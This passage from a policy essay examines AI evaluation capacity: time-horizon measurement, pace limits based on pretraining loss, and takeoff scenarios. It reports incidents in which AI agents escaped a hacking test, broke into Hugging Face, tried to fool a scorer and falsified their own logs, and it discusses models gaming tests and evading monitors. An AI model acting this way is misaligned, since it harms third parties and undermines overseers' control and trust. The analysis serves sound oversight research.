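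Developers will find these terms easiest to accept before they have a model they want to hide. Once a company has built one, it has strong commercial and security reasons to refuse access, and its government may refuse on its behalf. A company that had signed an agreement would still have those reasons, but it would have to break a public promise to act on them. Under most current arrangements, it can just decline the next request.

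## A shared science of measurement

Two testers with the same access to the same model can still get different scores. If one institute reports a dangerous ability and another reports none, the developer can quote whichever result it prefers, and a minister cannot tell which to trust. To avoid this, testers have to agree on what a test should measure and how to run it, state how uncertain their results are, and repeat one another's work.

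### Why two testers get different scores

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI agents fix real bugs in open-source software and get credit for fixes that pass automated tests. METR checked whether the software's maintainers would accept the fixes, and METR's *Notes* reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. If an agent passes the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, a tester who counts passes will report 80%, while one who asks the maintainers will report about 40%.

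Neither tester has made a mistake, because the two scores suit different decisions. A test is valid if its scores reflect the ability that matters for the decision. An attacker needs code that works once, so the 80% may be the better measure of danger. The 40% is more useful to a company that wants to replace programmers.

Testers may also give the model different tools, instructions or budgets, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but a setup adapted to the model comes closer to showing the most it can do, which testers looking for danger need to know. If testers publish both scores, with the budget and the number of attempts, others can repeat either result.

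Some differences between testers' scores are due to chance. If a model can do half of all tasks of some kind, and two testers each draw 100 of those tasks at random, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Even with identical methods, about one pair of testers in 20 would get scores at least 14 points apart. Readers who don't see error bars may mistake that gap for a real disagreement.

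The strongest check on a result is for another laboratory to repeat the whole test, but this conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. METR keeps tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it publishes its analysis code and run data. Outsiders can recalculate METR's results, and several have, but they can't test a new model on the private tasks.

### METR's time horizon

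A model that scores 90% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 20% on a hard test, so comparing models over several years requires a common scale. METR proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for four hours.

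METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates. The model then attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs, and METR checks the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

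METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Suppose *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The model will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, and anyone who writes a time horizon into a rule has to specify the success rate as well.

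"Half the time" partly describes which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | When METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
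| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's 20 November update, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. In the original paper, it had doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year.

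#### Where the scale stops working

The estimates become very uncertain when a model can do most of the tasks. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but human baselines for such tasks are expensive. If three people each attempted 50 week-long tasks, they would need 150 weeks of skilled work in total, and some attempts would fail.

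METR leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A claim that horizons double every few months is therefore much more reliable than a claim that a particular model has reached 40 hours. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time too.

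Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, so doublings among recent models are comparable. Some of the growth in horizons while models were passing through the range may have looked more impressive than it was.

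A larger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas much real work depends on context and judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on another index. But some gap would be expected from METR's own account, because METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer, not an experienced colleague, could do in two hours.

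METR has started to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", presents the November results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is evidence that institutes cannot yet leave the design of their tests to AI.

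METR already relies on other evidence to judge whether AI can automate AI research. In its summary of a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. Such a contest has no pass mark, so it can still distinguish between models that would pass every ordinary task.

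#### An index built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score without using human times. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Even the order of two models can therefore depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

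Epoch AI also tried six newer models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. If so, these measures can't prove that AI is improving exponentially or that a new model is a "big leap". They can still show which of two models is better at a kind of task and whether a model has passed an agreed threshold, which is all that most rules about AI need.

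### What countries have produced together

National institutes began coordinating their methods in November 2024, when nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises tested safeguards in ten languages and how agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking tasks. The institutes used these exercises to test their methods more than the models. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

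AISI's Inspect software makes this kind of comparison easier. An Inspect evaluation has separate components for the tasks, the instructions and tools given to the model, and the scoring. If two institutes get different results, they can swap one component at a time until they find the cause. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in early 2026, so a private evaluator and a government institute now use the same basic software. But testers using the same software can still choose different budgets or put different amounts of effort into elicitation.

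The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a wider group. Singapore gathered researchers in May, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the resulting research priorities in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office. Others worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. On evaluation, they asked for:

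- harder tests of hacking ability that keep pace with the best models;
- studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk;
- benchmarks that better predict how reliable AI agents will be in real use;
- tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested;
- secure access for independent testers.

The document sets a research agenda and explicitly does not set policy. Its contributors agreed on which measurements are missing but did not choose a test or a threshold. Still, Chinese and American researchers put their names to the same list, though China was not a founding member of the institutes' network. Any agreement between the two countries on the pace of AI would need at least that much common ground.

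### Measuring pace

Companies or countries that want to slow AI development together have to agree on what they are slowing and have a way to check that others are complying. A promise to "develop more carefully" is nearly impossible to enforce because nobody can say what would break it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as one such measure. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

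Loss has some advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can also measure it at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent. A limit on loss could therefore take effect before a dangerous model was finished, whereas most capability evaluations need a model that already works.

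The parties could limit the speed of progress as well as its level. According to Cotra and Denain's figures, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. If companies had agreed to a maximum fall of 0.05 a year, OpenAI would have used up a year's allowance in about four months at the later rate.

#### Why loss is not enough

Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for the most basic one, which is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning:

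| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A company could also change its reported loss by organising training or formatting the test differently.

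Comparing companies is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently, which also affects the result. A trusted tester could solve much of this by keeping a secret collection of text, running it through every company's models and reporting the loss per character instead of per token. That would require access to models straight after pretraining, but most current agreements only cover models close to release.

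Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures. Without these evaluators, a rival would have to trust Anthropic's own reports.

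Different measures can also lead to different conclusions. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in 2026, but two broad capability indices, the ECI and MCI, show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. If one party to an agreement had adopted loss and the other the ECI, the first would now accuse OpenAI of speeding up and the second would see no violation. The parties would find it easier to agree on a measure before knowing whom it would favour.

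An agreement can still work despite some measurement errors that would make a warning unreliable. Suppose all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be. A limit of 40 hours would then really be a limit of 20 hours for every company. That would be a serious mistake if 40 hours was supposed to mark the point where danger begins, but the limit would still be the same for all competitors. Errors that affect companies differently are more damaging to an agreement, because a company that suspects the measure favours its rivals has a reason to leave.

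### Objections to a common measure

Once a test decides whether a company may release a model, the company has a reason to train for the test. Scores can then rise without much change in the ability the test was supposed to measure, or stay low because the company trained the model to do badly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations, even when developers did not intend it.

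Testers can keep their tasks secret, as METR does, and replace them regularly. To make some replication possible, several institutes could hold separate secret sets of tasks, built to the same specification. If a model did much better on one set than on the others, the institutes could investigate whether tasks from that set had leaked. The institutes' network is well placed to organise this, although every extra set requires money and expert time.

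Measures built for today's models may also fail on very different ones. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. If companies had signed an agreement in 2023 that set a limit only on loss, they could have built the first reasoning models without coming near it. The time horizon depends instead on how long people take to complete tasks, so METR cannot time people on a task that no person has ever completed. AI has begun to complete such tasks.

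This objection is strongest against a measure that cannot change. An international agreement would be even harder to amend than a state law like California's SB 1047, with its fixed threshold for training costs. Some signatories would also benefit from an outdated measure and might resist replacing it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by giving each measure an expiry date, so that keeping it would require a new decision. They could also let a technical body such as the institutes' network propose replacements.

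The parties could also use several measures and treat crossing any one limit as a violation. A company that had learned to keep its loss high would still have to pass the other tests. Using more measures would also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent measures wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time, at least one would do so about 14% of the time. The parties would need people who could quickly find out whether an alarm was real, and would probably want to choose them before the first alarm.

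## What capacity still offers when takeoff is too fast for warning

If takeoff is too fast for warnings, evaluation capacity might still provide better safeguards, knowledge of where each developer stands, officials who can judge developers' claims, trusted channels for urgent news, investigation of incidents, and help verifying a pause. The case for building this capacity regardless of takeoff speed depends on these benefits alone.

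### Benefits that do not depend on warning

Testing can improve safeguards long before a takeoff starts. When a tester gets past a company's monitoring, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, the company can fix the weakness, and the fix stays in place whether or not anyone sees the takeoff coming. Safeguards can have a large effect. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack the infrastructure around them. According to its technical report on the incident, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

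OpenAI left those protections out in July to measure what the models could do without them. Internal models may also run without them in a fast takeoff, so testers who examine only the public product would be improving the wrong safeguards. Developers also test their own safeguards, so outside testers can take credit only for finding weaknesses the company would have missed.

Knowing each developer's starting position helps a government choose a response. Suppose one company's research suddenly accelerates, and officials are considering asking it to stop for a month. The company can stop without losing its lead if its nearest rival is three months behind, but if the rival is a week behind, the request will achieve little unless the rival stops too. Officials who have seen only released models may not be able to tell these situations apart.

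METR's spring survey of internal models at four companies provided some of this knowledge, but parts of it go out of date quickly. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 90-day-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.8 even before a takeoff begins. Other facts change more slowly, such as where a company keeps its computers, who can order a shutdown, and which models its monitoring covers.

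Officials would also have to judge what developers told them, and some claims are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

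*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why the HAWK result is easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert often has to confirm that the theorem matches the company's claim. An official with no such expert to call would have to trust the company or wait a few days, by which time the takeoff might be over.

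A trusted channel for urgent disclosure lets a developer report a danger without informing its competitors or potential thieves. It needs named people with security clearances, a secure way to communicate, and some understanding of what the government will do with the report. A company that expects a hasty ban, like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026, has a reason to delay reporting. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. That could get an urgent message to powerful people faster, but might make companies more careful about what they tell the centre's technical staff.

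Incident investigations don't need advance warning, because they begin after something has gone wrong, but there must be enough time afterwards to use the findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the July incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* 28 days after agreeing terms with OpenAI.

Testers could also help verify a pause. IFP wants CAISSI to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification tools, set up hardware to test them, and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, testers could confirm simpler facts, such as that known computer clusters had stopped or that staff could no longer query a model.

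Even a willing company may struggle to stop all work with a family of models. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its models had probably attacked Hugging Face, and by 23 July its staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July, so the shutdown took nine days even though OpenAI had every reason to find that version. Finding copies would be harder for an inspector if the company wanted to hide them.

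### One takeoff at three speeds

Suppose a company's AI agents unexpectedly start designing better successors with almost no human help, and the company calls the national testing institute the same afternoon. The institute has 25 experienced testers, the necessary security clearances and a standing access agreement. We can compare three cases, in which takeoff lasts a year, six weeks or four days from that afternoon. A year is long enough for warnings to be useful, but the comparison leaves them out to isolate the other benefits of testing capacity.

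If takeoff lasts a year, the institute can still build much of what it lacks. AISI recruited its first 23 researchers in under eight months, so new staff could arrive in time for the last few months. The company can replace its safeguards several times as its models outgrow them. Investigators could complete 13 consecutive inquiries as long as the one into the July incident, and the company could apply the lessons from each to the next model.

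If takeoff lasts six weeks, recruitment will hardly help. One 28-day investigation would fit, with two weeks left to use its findings. The company could also prepare one new set of safeguards, since OpenAI needed about four weeks to get Astra's ready for release. But the models might become too capable for those safeguards before the company finished them. Officials would have time for several meetings with the company, provided they already understood the subject.

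If takeoff lasts four days, the institute can use only what it has on the first afternoon. Its staff know whom to call and can start querying the newest model that evening. The company's automated monitoring may catch some dangerous behaviour. But nobody has time to negotiate a contract, vet a new expert or write a safeguard and test it properly.

| Benefit | A year | Six weeks | Four days |
|---|---|---|---|
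| Better safeguards | Several new rounds | Existing ones and perhaps one new round | Existing ones, while they still hold |
| Knowledge of starting positions | Regular updates | Useful but partly out of date | Mainly slow-changing facts, such as where the computers are |
| Officials who can judge claims | Existing staff and new recruits | Existing staff | Existing staff who are available within hours |
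| Channels for urgent disclosure | Possible to build from nothing | Useful if mostly ready | Useful only if already working |
| Incident investigation | About 13 in a row | One, with two weeks to spare | A rough first account at best |
| Checking a pause | Existing tools and some new ones | Existing tools | Confirming a shutdown at known sites, if inspectors are already there |

If takeoff lasts four days, most of the benefits still available come from earlier work, because they take far longer to prepare than to use. Suppose a benefit takes *b* days to prepare and *u* days to use. An institute that prepared in advance can use it if takeoff lasts longer than *u* days, but one that starts preparing when takeoff begins needs longer than *b* + *u* days. For example, if it takes 40 days to clear staff and set up a secure channel, and one day to send a message and get a considered reply, a prepared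 institute could use the channel in a four-day takeoff. An unprepared one would need more than 41 days.

Preparing early does not help if a benefit takes longer to use than the time available. Even if the institute signs the contract well in advance, a 28-day investigation will not fit into four days. Investigators would have to work faster, and the inquiry into the July incident gives some idea of how much they could shorten the work.

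### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

OpenAI's agents were taking routine tests of hacking ability when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders first. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July and reports that the company shut them out two days later. It told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own chronology includes several earlier signs of trouble:

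| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds a serious breach of an internal system and repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
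| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert starts the investigation that identifies the source |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the break-in to the public statement. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face privately on the ninth day. The agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to the discovery. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what its models had done.

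OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its staff had connected suspicious activity to the right test. But those in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. The company had data and alerts but lacked someone who could recognise their importance and stop the test. An experienced outside tester might have done so, though only with access to the alerts.

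A better channel could also have shortened the search. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies found they were looking at some of the same stolen credentials. If developers and the companies that host their work had a standing arrangement for comparing evidence, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have discovered this on the first call. But it would not have helped while Hugging Face was still trying to remove the agents.

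#### What outside testers contributed

Outside testers did not help detect or stop the break-in. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI with the response and checked important findings. OpenAI had already shut down the models when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed on 29 July to study the agents' behaviour.

The agreement came only eight days after the incident became public, partly because METR had already thought about what to ask in such an inquiry. It had just published a general plan for investigating misbehaving agents, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled questions in the plan. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

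Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

The most useful finding concerned the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had instead described an attempt to steal the test answers. A company that believed those accounts might hide the answers better, but its agents would still have impossible tasks and a reason to tamper with the scoring.

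The outsiders also improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI provided a much broader set, and the outsiders substantially expanded and revised their report. They believe the final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

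The investigators could not query the main model, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI let them examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the start of the permitted period, although nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later. By that earlier start date, the 27 June decision to let the test continue fell within the period, but judging OpenAI's response was outside their remit.

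#### How fast an investigation could be

Many of the records were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, the 1,300 records contained 6.5 billion tokens, and one person reading 400 tokens a minute for eight hours every day would need about 90 years to finish them. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, enough to read everything once in under three hours, and later raised the limit to 400 million, which cut the time to about 16 minutes. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

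As a result, reading now took much less time than choosing the right records, understanding them and checking the AI agents' work. The investigators mistook one message-board name for a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. Their AI assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

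Such an investigation might produce a first account within two days, the length of the initial visit, if the contract was ready and the company had already collected the right data. In a four-day takeoff, that account could help the company decide which models to shut down. But it would be an early draft, based largely on the work of an AI system that might share the faults under investigation.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

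Deliberate tests produced another surprise. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use.

A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but said there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

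In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

The companies did not publish exact dates for the discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate how prompt the reports were. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private conversations to the summer. If that is right, the government had months to consider its response, and the case shows that tests gave useful warning at today's pace of AI progress. It also shows that a confidential channel can work, since the matter stayed secret until the government was ready to speak.

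In a six-week takeoff, the same message might arrive in time, but most of the repairs would not. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. But Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Engineers had been preparing for quantum computers, and that preparation also protects the traffic against weaknesses that AI found, and would do so just as well in a four-day takeoff.

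#### Whether AI testing institutes mattered

Developers' own tests found the weaknesses, and older security agencies appear to have handled most of the response. VandeHei reports that the companies told both the NSA and CAISSI, and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. But he describes no contribution by CAISSI and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test top models and deal with an encryption crisis. In Britain, the NCSC provided the public confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, traces its information to an NSA briefing and describes no role for AISI.

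This is weak evidence that the institutes did nothing, because the work was secret and CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, but it is better evidence that governments did not have to rely on them. The NSA and the NCSC already had cryptographers, secure buildings and a trusted way to share secrets. They used that older relationship to share news of a serious weakness a few weeks after the White House had asked companies to keep new models from AISI.

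Older agencies also have their greatest advantage in encryption. Governments have employed codebreakers for generations, but no government has comparable experience with AI agents that cooperate against their developer's wishes. When OpenAI needed outside help to understand such agents in July, it went to METR and Redwood. Governments may need AI testers mainly for problems like that one, and could place testers alongside existing specialists for codes and ordinary hacking. AISI already works this way to some extent, since the NCSC reviewed the design of AISI's hardest simulated network.

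The December case is less informative about checking a pause. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, the NSA disputed accounts that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public record doesn't show whether any research stopped. Even an inspector would find this difficult to check, because a company can use the same computers for codebreaking research and for harmless mathematics.

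### A takeoff of days with misaligned systems

Evaluation capacity is hardest to justify if takeoff lasts four days and the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A sceptic can argue that nothing testers had prepared would change the outcome. By the second day, the systems would be far more capable than the ones the safeguards were built for. They could mislead the company's staff, who would then unknowingly mislead officials. They could copy themselves elsewhere before anyone ordered a pause. People alerted through a secure channel could do nothing to help, and an investigation would finish after the outcome was settled.

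The July incident supports parts of this argument. OpenAI's agents spent 11 days on the internet before the decisive alert, almost three times as long as the whole takeoff. Some of the agents studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records. After the incident, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough.

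For the sceptic's conclusion to hold, all of the following would have to be true:

- The takeoff really does take days, and no shortage of computing power or need for slow experiments stretches it into weeks.
- The systems are misaligned when the takeoff begins or become so almost immediately.
- The existing safeguards fail from the start, while the systems are still close to human level.
- Nobody can stop the systems in the first hours, for example by shutting down a data centre.
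- Earlier testing has not made any of these conditions less likely.

The condition about early safeguards is uncertain. Takeoff starts, by definition, with AI at roughly human level, and Hugging Face removed hundreds of capable agents in two days without knowing what they were. If systems stayed near human level for the first tenth of a four-day takeoff, the company would have about ten hours. Automated monitoring could detect a problem and shut down a cluster in that time, but a government would struggle to make any decision. Whether the monitoring worked would depend on how thoroughly testers had attacked it beforehand.

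The last condition is the hardest to defend. Tests influence how companies train and supervise their models, and OpenAI has made evaluation part of its plan to prevent another July. If years of such work made the systems that enter a takeoff even slightly less likely to be misaligned, it could change the outcome without anyone acting during the four days. The sceptic can reply that training against tests may only teach models to behave well when they recognise a test. If that is the usual result, the systems only appear better aligned, and the condition may hold after all.

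Someone who accepts every condition should not pay for evaluation capacity for its benefits in a fast takeoff. Most people will be less certain, and their degree of doubt changes how much the capacity must be worth. In the earlier worked example, it had to be worth more than 25 in a fast takeoff to cover its cost and the damage from false reassurance. If the sceptic is right about half of all fast takeoffs, and the capacity is worth nothing in those, it has to be worth more than 50 in the other half. If the sceptic is right about nine in ten, it has to be worth more than 250 in the remaining tenth.

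## Whether anyone would act on the results

At any takeoff speed, evaluation capacity is valuable only if somebody uses what testers find. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, testing was worth 6 because the developer kept the weights private if the test revealed danger. A developer who publishes the weights regardless of the result gets an average of 2 with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing to that developer.

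An option can be valuable even if nobody exercises it. For example, a developer may fix a model because it expects officials to block the release otherwise. But this works only while the developer believes officials would block it.

### What acting on a result requires

People will act on evaluation results only if someone has already set a threshold for unacceptable results. A particular person must also have the authority to decide, a response ready to use, and the willingness to accept its drawbacks. OpenAI met all these conditions when it tested Astra. Its Preparedness Framework set the threshold, and its managers controlled the model, could tighten security within a day, and accepted a delay of several weeks.

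If each of the four conditions independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This is barely above the 40% needed to make building now worthwhile in the worked example. In practice the conditions are connected, because a government determined to act can quickly appoint somebody with authority, while a reluctant one may never meet the other three.

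### Results that changed releases

The easiest way to act on a test is to fix the flaws it reveals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but that doesn't show the vulnerabilities were fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) provides better evidence of repairs. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to fixes. The American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Such repairs require little sacrifice from a company, so they reveal less about what it would do if a result threatened a launch.

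Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case. Anthropic let its staff start using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had never held such a review before wide internal use. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it would give the model to only a small number of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision to the hacking findings.

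IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* gives a different reason, that Anthropic agreed to slow the wider launch in response to a backlash. The backlash may have prolonged the restriction, but it can't explain the original decision, because Anthropic announced that decision together with the model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on the partner programme, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built.

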